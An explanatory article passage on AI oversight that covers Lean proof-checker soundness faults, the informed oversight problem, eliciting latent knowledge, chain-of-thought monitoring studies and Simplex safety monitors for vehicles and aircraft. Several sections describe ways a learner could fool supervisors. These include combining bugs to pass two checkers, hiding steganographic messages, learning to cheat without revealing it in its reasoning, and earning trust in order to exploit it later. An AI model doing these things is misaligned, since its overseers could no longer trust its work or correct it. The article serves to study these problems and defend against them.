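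Once people started looking for faults in the kernel, they found more. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (10 August 2026) list 12 kernel changes, including the two July fixes. The developers label five of the changes as repairs to definite soundness faults, and two of those faults had affected comparator's users.

In September the security company Trail of Bits reported a different kind of fault, which it had found while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a low-level string function whose compiled version could return a different answer from its logical definition. The two answers produce a contradiction, from which any statement can be derived, and the company used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel worked correctly. The proof uses an extra axiom stating that the result of compiled code can be trusted, and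 Lean lists this axiom when a user checks what the theorem depends on.

| Date | Location of the fault | Would a kernel check in a separate process have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Front end of Lean 4.9.0 | Yes |
| 22 July 2026 | Kernel, open to programs in the same process | Yes |
| 28 July 2026 | Kernel, nested data types | No |
| 10 August 2026 | Kernel, a further fault that affected comparator | No |
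| September 2026 | Compiled string function | Yes, if the rules forbid the extra axiom |

Separate checking handles most of these cases and takes few resources, so there is little reason to train a prover with anything weaker. The two remaining rows list faults in the checker itself, which need a different fix.

### Smaller kernels

Paulson responded to the Collatz affair by asking why code for nested data types belongs in a kernel at all. He opens *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, by conceding that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, his own proof assistant, and that a "monstrous" one may appear tomorrow. He objects to how much a bug can affect.

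When a user defines a type of trees in Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used version of Isabelle, a program outside the kernel constructs the type from simpler ones and proves the properties it should have. If the program contains a mistake, a proof fails and the user gets an error message. In Lean, the kernel accepts the definition directly and generates the rules for reasoning about it, so the same mistake can make a contradiction provable. Lean's kernel fills a directory of C++ files, whereas the kernel of HOL Light, a system related to Isabelle/HOL, is about 500 lines long.

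Lean's kernel can evaluate recursive functions, so a proof may contain the single step "compute both sides and compare" where HOL Light would need a long chain of inferences. Short proofs matter a great deal in Lean because it stores them. Systems in the LCF tradition can expand everything into tiny steps because they discard the steps afterwards. Paulson also makes this connection, and suggests that only the systems with proof objects seem to need so much in the kernel. Another reason for Lean's choice is that its users want definitions that run as programs.

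His argument seems right about where the danger lies, and the August list supports it, since several of the changes concern nested types or other inductive definitions. But Lean may not be able to follow his advice now, because its huge library depends on the present rules. One proposal among Lean's users would follow his advice in part. Code outside the kernel would translate a nested type into simpler ones, and the kernel would only check the translation.

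Another approach is to keep the kernel and prove it correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, so that one can prove theorems about it. He has proved parts of it correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug. Such a proof can rule out slips like a forgotten check, but one must still trust the underlying logic, since no system can certify its own.

### More checkers

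The third response is to have more people write checkers. *Lean4Lean* argues that testing is the wrong tool for soundness bugs, because they come from errors the developer never thought of and so never tested for. A different developer writing another checker may think of those errors.

In January 2026, Breitner set up the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison that tests whether checkers accept valid exported proofs and reject invalid ones. By late February it had five checkers, including a deliberately simple kernel that Breitner had written himself. By late November it had 36, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. The official kernel and a checker called nano-lean both gave the expected verdict on all 150 valid and 97 invalid proofs. Nano-lean checked Mathlib in about a minute of processor time, while the official kernel needed 34 minutes. A second checker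 can therefore verify even a very large proof in little processor time.

The tests include faults that people have already found, and the developers of the official kernel have fixed those. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out faults that nobody has found yet.

The number 36 also overstates how many independent checks there are. The Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Carneiro's checker as "not really an independent implementation", because he derived it from the official kernel. It had the July fault as well. Another entry, *Checker "sonanoda"*, started as a copy of nanoda. Even separately written checkers tend to fail in the same places, because everyone finds the same parts of the logic difficult. In the November results, six checkers accepted the same invalid proof about nested types. Two pairs among them each look like variants of a single program, but that still leaves four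 different programs that made the same mistake.

Checker developers also lack an agreed standard. Breitner asked in February whether the specification is whatever the official kernel does, including its oddities. Nanoda had accepted some declarations labelled as theorems that did not state propositions. This could not lead to a contradiction, but the official kernel rejected them, so Bailey changed Nanoda to match. For such cases, there is no settled definition of a correct supervisor. Agreement between checkers also becomes weaker evidence of correctness as their developers copy the official kernel more closely.

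### Two checkers against a learner that searches

De Moura's postmortem concludes from the July incident that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. This reasoning is good for honest mistakes. If one flawed proof in a million gets past checker A, one in a million gets past checker B, and the two events are independent, then one flawed proof in a trillion gets past both.

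A prover that searches for accepted proofs doesn't draw its errors at random. Suppose it can see each checker's verdict separately. It needs about a million attempts to find a fault in A and another million to find one in B. If it can combine the two faults in one proof, the cost is

1,000,000 + 1,000,000 + the cost of combining them

and not 1,000,000 × 1,000,000. A thief who can feel each wheel of a combination lock click into place saves work in the same way.

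Proofs often allow such combinations because they are built from parts. The July fault left one part of a definition unchecked by A, so the prover could put anything there, including something B would wrongly accept. Some pairs of faults can't be combined this way. If every false proof that A accepts has some feature that B always rejects, the pair is safe, however many attempts the prover makes. Safety against a learner that searches for faults depends on whether any false proof passes both checkers and how hard it is to find. The two error rates are of little use in judging either, because they were measured on honest mistakes.

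The reward for fooling a proof checker is also unusually large. A prover that finds an accepted proof of a contradiction can reuse it to prove any later theorem, whereas a wrong program that passes a test suite succeeds on only one problem. Training would immediately reinforce the prover's use of the contradiction.

The product applies again if the prover learns only whether both checkers accepted. The prover then gets no reward for exploiting a fault in A alone, because B rejects the proof, and it can't tell that it has found one of the two faults it needs. A supervisor can get much of this benefit by training on one checker and keeping another for final acceptance. If a proof passes the training checker but fails the other, people are alerted to the fault and can repair it before the prover has built on it.

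A second checker helps most when the prover has no information about either checker. Lean's kernel, nanoda and the reports of their bugs are all public. A language model that can run programs could test each checker privately, or use a bug report from its training text. Old copies are especially exposed, so the notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) urge anyone guarding against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. A second checker is still well worth the minute of processor time it takes. But I would not rely heavily on having two, because de Moura's conclusion rests on an attack that did find both bugs, and within about a week of the fix to one of them.

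### What no kernel checks

Even a flawless kernel would have accepted the disproof of the misformalized Poincaré conjecture, because kernels don't check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning.

Small conventions can make a formal statement differ from what its writer intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The formula (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* therefore fails for *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, where the left side is 3. Mistakes that make a statement false are often found, because a prover that can't prove the statement may disprove it. It is more dangerous when a mistake makes the statement too easy to prove. For example, if a theorem begins "for every number that is greater than 3 and less than 2", the kernel will accept a two-line proof of any conclusion, because no such number exists. Rewarding a prover for accepted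 proofs gives it no incentive to report the mistake.

It helps to ask for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, prove a few special cases whose answers are known, or have the prover try to prove the negation. None of these checks is conclusive, so someone who understands the subject still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Paulson adds that people should be able to read the proof as well, since steps that don't follow the expected line of reasoning can reveal a wrong definition. This is good advice for a proof of a few pages, but impractical when the proof has 13 million lines.

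How much someone has to read depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can compare the formal version with the original in a minute. A theorem in modern geometry may rest on hundreds of definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning.

Software is harder still, because there is often no original to compare with. Paulson is especially critical of computer security, where he thinks people have often chosen a dubious formal model to get the result they wanted. A later inspection of one program verified in Lean found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, and nobody had specified that this shouldn't happen. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that the compiled program needs to run.

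The supervisor has to control the theorem statement as well as the proof checker. Comparator reads the statement from a file the prover can't edit, so the prover can't replace the theorem with an easier one. This offers no protection if a language model also wrote that file. As people let language models translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, the prover may end up writing the statement it is supposed to prove.

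## Why a stronger supervisor may still be unable to judge

Lean's kernel can check the work of provers that are far better than it is at finding proofs, because they have to submit the whole proof. Most outputs come with no such proof. Without one, a supervisor may be better than the learner at every skill the task requires and still misjudge the learner's work, because producing it involved reasoning that the supervisor never did. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this in 2016 as the informed oversight problem. Jessica Taylor's March 2016 article for Arbital states it in general terms.

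Let *U*(*y*) be the value of an output *y* to the supervisor, and *B*(*y*) the reward the supervisor gives for it. Training on *B* leads the learner to do its best on *U* only if the learner can't predict where *B* and *U* will differ. If it can predict that a worthless output will get a high reward, training favours that output.

In one of Christiano's examples, the learner uses a library to write a critical analysis of some topic, and the supervisor wants original work. The supervisor can read only a small fraction of the library while grading. It may write better essays than the learner and still not know that a paragraph comes from a book it hasn't read.

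### Three outputs that are hard to judge

The simplest case is the Sudoku fragment mentioned at the start, which the supervisor can't judge without the rest of the learner's grid. Once it has the rest, it needs only 27 checks, one for each row, column and box.

Another example in Arbital uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. SHA-256, for instance, turns any string into 256 bits. Suppose the supervisor wants a string that the function produces from some input beginning with 111. The learner picks 128 random bits *x*, applies the function once to 111*x*, and submits the result, which looks random to the supervisor. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of *x*, so testing them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. If the learner reveals *x*, the supervisor can apply the function once to 111*x* and compare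 the output with the submitted string.

In another example, the supervisor wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden message. A learner can hide a message by slightly changing the brightness of thousands of pixels according to a secret key. To anyone without the key, the changes look like ordinary noise. The supervisor can't tell which pictures contain messages, so it has to give them all the same score, and training on equal scores doesn't discourage hidden messages.

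The first two conditions require that something exists, either a full grid or a suitable *x*, and the learner can show it. The condition on the picture requires that no key and no method of encoding would reveal a message, and a learner that produced a clean picture has no short proof of this. There is a short proof only when the picture does hide a message, since anyone with the key can read it, but a learner that hid one has no reason to hand over the key.

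The learner could instead try to prove that it had no opportunity to hide anything, for example by taking its bits from a source of random numbers that it doesn't control. That may work if the output is allowed to be a random string. But if the output must be a picture that looks like a cat, the learner still has many choices in how to make it, and the article expresses doubt that the method extends far. An unsigned comment below the article adds that realistic cases have many arguments on both sides, so the practical question is how to get the learner to volunteer the arguments against its own work.

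### When seeking approval is seeking the good

Christiano's analysis begins with an ideal case, where both parties are perfect Bayesian reasoners. They start from the same probabilities and update them correctly on what they observe. Let *L* be the learner's information and *S* the supervisor's. The supervisor rewards an output with its best estimate of the output's value:

*B*(*y*) = E[*U*(*y*) | *S*]

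If *S* includes everything in *L*, then the reward the learner expects is

E[*B*(*y*) | *L*] = E[ E[*U*(*y*) | *S*] | *L* ] = E[*U*(*y*) | *L*]

The last expression is the learner's own estimate of the output's value, so the learner maximises its expected reward by choosing the output with the highest estimate.

Suppose the learner designs a bridge and gives it a 60% chance of being sound. The supervisor knows everything the learner knows and also has a test result. A sound design always passes the test, and an unsound one passes half the time. The learner expects a pass with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The supervisor would consider the design sound with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 after a pass and 0 after a failure. The learner therefore expects the supervisor's estimate to average 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as its own. Suppose instead that the learner also knows a bolt is cracked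 and the supervisor doesn't. The learner then knows the bridge is unsafe, but the bridge still has a 50% chance of passing the test and receiving an estimate of 0.75.

The equation does not hold for reasoners with limited time to think, even if they have observed the same things. A perfect Bayesian reasoner knows every logical consequence of its information. In the Sudoku example, both parties have the rules and the printed clues, which determine whether the fragment is correct, so a perfect reasoner would know the answer immediately. A real supervisor has to search for it, and the learner may already have searched where the supervisor doesn't look. *S* then includes the learner's observations but not its conclusions.

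Extra computing time helps the supervisor only if it is spent on the same computations the learner performed. With a million times the learner's computing time, the supervisor in the one-way example could test a million of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of *x*.

### Asking for explanations

A cautious supervisor could reject every output whose merits it doesn't understand. It would then lose good outputs that it can't recognise in advance, as happens with MONA. The rule's scope is also hard to define, since any real action has some consequences the supervisor understands and others it doesn't.

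The supervisor could instead reward explanations for being informative. Suppose a copied essay gets 10 points if the copying goes unnoticed, and an explanation that reveals the copying earns 4 points but lowers the essay's grade to 0. The learner does better by keeping quiet, with 10 points instead of 4. Raising the reward for the explanation to 12 makes matters worse, because a learner that would earn 9 points for an honest essay and its explanation can now earn 12 by copying on purpose and confessing.

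Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposes to separate the two rewards in time. The supervisor grades each output before seeing its explanation, but uses what it learned from all earlier explanations. The supervisor then rewards the explanation only if it learns something new from it. In the example with the smaller reward, the first copied essay earns 10 points and its explanation another 4. The supervisor now knows the trick, so neither a second essay copied in the same way nor its explanation earns anything. Each output is a separate episode, so the learner gains nothing by doing badly now to score better later.

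During such training, the learner gets the most reward by finding new tricks and disclosing them. The disclosures are useful if they teach the supervisor general lessons, such as to check a certain kind of source, but not if each explanation covers only one essay. Saunders also points out that a learner may be able to carry out a deception long before it can explain it well. Until then, training rewards the deception and the supervisor can't detect it. The scheme also makes it harder to learn to explain, because each type of explanation gets a high reward only once.

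### Rare checks with heavy penalties

A supervisor that only occasionally detects forbidden outputs can compensate with a larger penalty. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for criminal law in 1789. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders applies it to the library example by making the penalty inversely proportional to the probability of detection.

To simplify his example, suppose the library holds 10,000 books, the supervisor compares each essay with one book drawn at random, and an essay can earn at most 1 point. If the drawn book shows that the essay is copied, the learner receives −2 divided by the probability of drawing that book, which is −20,000. An essay copied from a single book then earns on average

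0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 20,000 ≈ −1

Copying therefore doesn't pay, although the supervisor misses it 9,999 times out of 10,000.

This works as intended only if the learner knows whether its essay will count as copied. A learner that writes about Shakespeare may accidentally repeat something from five books it has never read, and its expected reward then falls to about −9. It might prefer to write about an obscure blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. It also has an incentive to choose outputs in which any faults would be hardest to find. Saunders suggests basing the penalty on the overall probability of detection, so that the expected penalty depends only on how likely the output is to be forbidden. The supervisor rarely knows the probability of detection, so it would have to use a cautiously low estimate.

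A more serious difficulty is that a learner trained by reinforcement learns only from penalties it receives. The variance of the reward for a copied essay is about 0.0001 × 20,000² = 40,000, so estimating the average to within 1 point takes roughly 40,000 copied essays. Until the first detection, every copied essay earns its full grade. If the probability of detection were one in a billion, no penalty would occur in training, and the rule would have no effect on the learner. A supervisor that guessed keys at random to find hidden messages would succeed far less often than one time in a billion.

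A learner that understands the rule could calculate the expected penalty without receiving it. However, reinforcement learning doesn't train a learner to avoid a penalty it has only read about. The supervisor could show it prepared examples of copying and their penalties, but the learner might learn that only those kinds of copying are punished.

### A supervisor that knows whatever the learner knows

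An alternative to adjusting the rewards is to ask what properties a supervisor would need for the problem to disappear. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation. Making this definition precise requires specifying what a computation believes and what "better informed" means.

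The supervisor's beliefs are its answers. The learner may not answer questions, so we have to ascribe beliefs to it. If a chess program makes a move and we assume it is trying to win, we can infer that it expects the resulting line of play to succeed. Other assumptions lead to other beliefs, and the supervisor has to be better informed than every set of beliefs that a reasonable method could ascribe to the learner. A method is unreasonable if it does the difficult reasoning that it credits to the learner. For example, a program doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true just because it answers "yes" to every question.

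Being better informed can't mean being closer to the truth on every question, because even true evidence sometimes moves an estimate in the wrong direction. The definition therefore takes the viewpoint of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations, E¹ the supervisor's and E² the learner's. Then E¹ dominates E² if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

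E[*X* | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[*X*] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

Suppose the supervisor gives a 2% probability that an essay is copied, while the learner gives 99%. If the supervisor dominates the learner, the observer, knowing both numbers, should still say 2%. This makes sense only if the supervisor has already taken into account whatever made the learner so sure.

With such a supervisor, rewards are safe to maximise. If the learner chooses one output over another because it earns more reward, the supervisor judges that output better, and the observer agrees. This is difficult to achieve when the supervisor is only slightly more powerful than the learner, as it would have to be in practice. The proposal allows the supervisor to use the learner as a hint, for example by sharing its weights throughout training.

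*Towards formalizing universality* is fairly optimistic about learners that reason in familiar ways. If a learner deduces its answers from axioms, a supervisor with the same training data can confirm that the axioms explain the data and then repeat the deductions. The supervisor's task is harder if the learner simulates a room atom by atom. The simulation may determine whether Alice is lying to Bob, but the supervisor has to discover which patterns of atoms correspond to Alice and Bob. Methods that work for no known reason are the hardest to judge. The supervisor may see that such a method's past predictions were right but be unable to interpret the intermediate results that produced them.

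A learner's record of success is some evidence that its answers are right, even when the supervisor can't check them. Mathematicians came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's intuitions because so many of them turned out to be provable. "His intuitions are reliable" is a simpler explanation of that record than "his intuitions are reliable only where people can check them", so it is reasonable to extend some trust to the unchecked ones. This reasoning fails for a learner that gives correct answers to win trust and exploit it later, because its past record would be the same as a reliable learner's.

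One problem with the definition is that it depends on the observer. If someone knows a fact that the supervisor lacks, even a random number they just thought of, then from their viewpoint the supervisor can't dominate anything. Engineers may therefore consider a supervisor universal when its users have good reason not to. A commenter also objected that outputs alone never determine an agent's beliefs, because different beliefs and a different kind of irrationality can always explain the same outputs. Christiano replied that the supervisor has to compete with every reasonable ascription of beliefs, and that arbitrary ones add no difficulty because nothing makes them accurate.

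Another objection is that a supervisor could know everything the finished learner knows and still miss deception. Suppose that some process during training identified the situations in which deception would be advantageous, and that training stored only the resulting list of actions in the learner's weights. The finished learner would follow the list, but we could not ascribe to it any belief about deception. To catch the problem, the supervisor would have to be better informed than the whole training process.

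### Reading the learner's reasoning

The most direct remedy is to show the supervisor the learner's thoughts as well as its output. Arbital notes that the supervisor then has to understand something about how the learner works. This is easy if the learner looks up books in the library, because the supervisor can record which books it opened and compare the essay with them. But there is no such record for a book the learner memorised during training, and the book's text is spread over the network's weights.

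Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor can read it. How much the supervisor learns from it depends on whether the model needs to write down the relevant thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) inserted hints about the answers into test questions and examined cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A model can adopt a suggested answer without writing any steps, so its written reasoning can omit the hint and still look complete.

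Written reasoning is more useful to a supervisor on harder tasks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had one language model look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The supervising model caught 95% of cases when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the programming model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it, so the supervisor lost that evidence.

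These experiments used models from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for later ones. Written reasoning was still useful in OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, where it revealed that a model remembered the release notes. Reasoning that reveals such knowledge is good evidence that the model has it, but the absence of that knowledge from a trace is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, particularly if the supervisor has rewarded innocent-looking traces.

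### Training the learner to report what it knows

A supervisor that can't read the learner's knowledge could train the learner to answer questions about what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this approach in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A trained predictor takes a plan for the machinery and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video for each plan, and the system carries out the plan whose video they like best.

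Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan for guarding a diamond might let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has to represent the picture somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show, but people watching the camera see only a diamond. More cameras would help for a while, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might deceive every camera, and because it seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to guard against one's own security system.

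They therefore add a "reporter", a second output of the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in space, for example, the translator finds the position that holds the diamond and says whether it is inside the vault.
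- A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Both reporters, the translator and the simulator, answer correctly on 1,000 simple scenes with correct labels, so this training data can't distinguish them. They differ when a picture hides a theft, where the translator correctly answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabelled five of the scenes, the simulator would reproduce all five mistakes and match every label, while the translator would match only 995.

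The people in this story are weaker than the predictor, but a stronger supervisor faces the same difficulty wherever the learner knows something the supervisor doesn't. The supervisor labels scenes according to what it believes, so a reporter that predicts those beliefs fits the labels perfectly. Christiano and colleagues describe the predictor as a network of explicit probabilities, though no real predictor is one. They defend this simplification by arguing that we shouldn't rely on a training method in a messier case if it fails in such a simple one.

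Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one contest entry comparing two worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other the camera has been hacked and the diamond is gone. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the camera would, has to give the same answers in both, so rewarding reporters whose answers differ penalizes it. But differing answers can still be false, since a reporter could say the diamond is gone in the first world and safe in the second.

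### Estimating behaviour from the learner's structure

More recent work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to avoid relying on either questions or samples of behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, describes methods that use a network's weights to estimate how it will behave. If a learner does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a supervisor that tests a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of finding no such failures to train against.

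ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. The account illustrates this with whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. If 520 of 1,000 tested numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, ordinary sampling estimates the average score as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that the two scores should be about equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The 1,000 results then give no information about the other numbers, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

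The estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. If the scores had a hidden pattern, the estimator would miss it until someone pointed it out. ARC hopes that whenever such an estimate fails, it fails for a structural reason that someone can add to the estimator as advice.

The method already works for some simple networks. ARC has an algorithm that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's mean, spread and other features of its shape. For a given accuracy, the algorithm estimates the network's average output with less computation than running the network on random inputs. This result holds on average over networks with random weights. Training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and according to the account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of finding and using such structure.

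The supervisor also cannot calculate how often the learner will receive different inputs, such as how often people will ask a chatbot about homework. ARC accepts learning this from samples because nobody has optimised the world's questions to fool a supervisor, whereas training may well have optimised the learner to do so.

ARC would also like to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, as the predicted video of the diamond does. According to the account, nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

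Even a complete theory of structure might not let a supervisor judge a finished model. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, a supervisor could learn no more from studying them than from running the network. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms. No supervisor, however capable, could use this method on a finished model without a record of its training.

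## Safety monitors above learned controllers in vehicles and aircraft

A safety monitor in a car or an aircraft only has to check whether a simpler controller could still keep the vehicle safe, and switch to that controller while it can still do so. The monitor doesn't have to judge how well the learner drives or flies. Its check may need only a distance, a speed and a formula, even if the learner is a neural network with millions of parameters.

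The idea of a safety monitor is older than the learned controllers it now supervises. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on an aviation standard, traces the name "Simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. Lui Sha, one of Seto's co-authors, applied the architecture to aircraft in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity".

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is slow but formally verified, and the other is fast but too complex to verify. The fast program runs first. A small verified program lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item, and then checks that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is therefore correct whatever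 the fast program does.

Often nobody can tell whether a steering command was the right one. Sha therefore proposes accepting any command that leaves the vehicle in a state that a simpler secondary controller can still handle. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal controller is complex and efficient, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions where the secondary one can fly it stably. Neither controller is learned, but the same arrangement can supervise a neural network.

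### The recoverable set and the switching condition

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operational limits. The recoverable set is a set of admissible states that the vehicle never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. A car heading for a wall at 20 m/s from two metres away hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

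Suppose the backup controller of a car can only brake. Let *v* be the car's speed, *b* its braking deceleration, and *t* the delay before the brakes take effect, during which the car keeps its speed. An obstacle at distance *d* leaves the car in a recoverable state if

*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

At 20 m/s, with a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow down and another 40 before it stops. The monitor must therefore take over before the obstacle is within 50 metres, even if the learned controller's plan would steer the car safely around it. At 30 m/s, the distance is 105 metres. The delay no longer applies once the car has begun to brake, so a full description of the car's state must include the state of the brakes.

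A monitor that checks ten times a second needs a further margin. Between checks, the car travels about 2 metres and, if it can accelerate at 3 m/s², its stopping distance grows by about 1.4 metres. The monitor is therefore safe if it takes over at about 53.4 metres, however badly the learned controller behaves before the next check.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a less restrictive test, which predicts what would happen if the learned controller's command ran for one interval and the safety controller then took over. If the obstacle is 52.5 metres away, a command to hold the speed passes because the car will be 50.5 metres away at the next check and needs 50 metres to stop. A command to accelerate fails because the car would then need about 51.4 metres to stop.

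If the car starts in a recoverable state, either test keeps it in one. Every command that passes leads to another recoverable state, and when a command fails, the safety controller keeps the car recoverable. By induction, this holds at every time step, regardless of how the learned controller works.

An aircraft has more variables than a distance and a speed. Engineers often describe its recoverable set with an inequality *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1, where *x* lists the deviations from steady flight and *P* is a matrix of weights derived from the backup controller. In a simple case with a pitch error of *p* degrees that is changing by *r* degrees per second, the condition might be

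*p*²/100 + *r*²/25 < 1

An error of 6 degrees changing by 3 degrees per second gives 0.72, so the aircraft is recoverable. An error of 8 degrees changing by 4 degrees per second gives 1.28, so the monitor must take over before the aircraft reaches that state.

Like the shields described earlier, such a set comes from calculations made before the vehicle moves. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) instead computes, while the car is driving, every position the car could reach in a short time. If this region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach, the safety controller takes over. This method can respond to situations that nobody analysed in advance, but the computation must finish before the next decision is due.

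### Why the monitor can be simpler than the learner

The monitor in the car example can supervise a learner that steers, plans routes and tells good drivers from bad ones, even though it can do none of these itself. This is possible because the monitor controls the switch and needs to find only one backup manoeuvre that works to let the learner continue. A supervisor grading the drive would also have to compare the learner's choice with better routes and smoother manoeuvres, including some it had never considered.

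This simplicity makes the checker incomplete. It rejects some commands that would have turned out well, such as a swerve into an empty lane, because the backup controller couldn't have kept the car safe if the swerve had failed.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, the simple component runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the design allows for. In the car, a braking program that shares memory with the neural network or waits for it to finish a calculation gives no protection. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that, even with these properties, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system under both controllers fails, the backup may fail too.

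*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the broader term "run-time assurance" and describes two views of what engineers must verify beforehand. In the first, they must verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switch. The second allows the backup to be unverified too, provided that the system checks the backup's plan before relying on it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second view in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery).

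In a car, the second approach could have the backup controller propose, before each learned command runs, a complete plan for stopping afterwards. The monitor simulates the command followed by the plan. If both are safe, the car carries out the command and stores the plan. If not, it follows the plan stored at the previous step, which has already passed this check. A neural network can then supply the backup plans, since a bad plan fails the simulation. The trusted base still includes the simulation and its model of the car.

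Mehmood and colleagues proved this architecture safe and tested it on simulated groups of F-16s. The neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft didn't collide. The proof covers collisions within the model and doesn't show how closely real F-16s would match that model.

### Returning control and retraining

In the traditional design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the neural network when conditions allow and retrains the network after it proposes a potentially unsafe action. The researchers applied it to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas, and report that retraining can make a controller safer without reducing its performance too much.

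The thresholds for taking over and returning control should be well apart. If the monitor took over at 53 metres and returned control at 54, a car creeping towards an obstacle could alternate between the two controllers many times, which Nagarajan and colleagues call chattering.

Retraining also encourages the learner to avoid takeovers. If the monitor's model of the vehicle is inaccurate, retraining may favour manoeuvres that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

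### Run-time assurance in aviation

The standards organisation ASTM published its first standard on run-time assurance in 2017, for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to crewed aircraft. It includes worked examples with a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an aircraft's flight control.

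Nagarajan and colleagues, describing a draft of this edition, explain that the monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level that the learner's function requires. Aviation assigns these levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. If a learned autopilot performs a level A function, the monitor, switch and backup need level A evidence, but the network doesn't. Engineers can then retrain the network with fewer changes to the aircraft's certification, which would otherwise be a large obstacle.

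The guarantee holds only where both a monitor and a backup work. Suppose a learned autopilot can fly between 50 and 150 knots, but the backup has been shown to work only up to 120. The designers must either build another backup for higher speeds or keep the autopilot at or below 120 knots.

Systems with several monitors also need a way to settle conflicts. One monitor may command a climb to avoid a hill while another commands a descent to avoid an aircraft. NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center worked on this problem in its Traveler project. In 2020, Skoog, Hook and Ryan proposed settling such conflicts by comparing risks. ASTM's draft required the designer to define clear priorities but did not specify a method.

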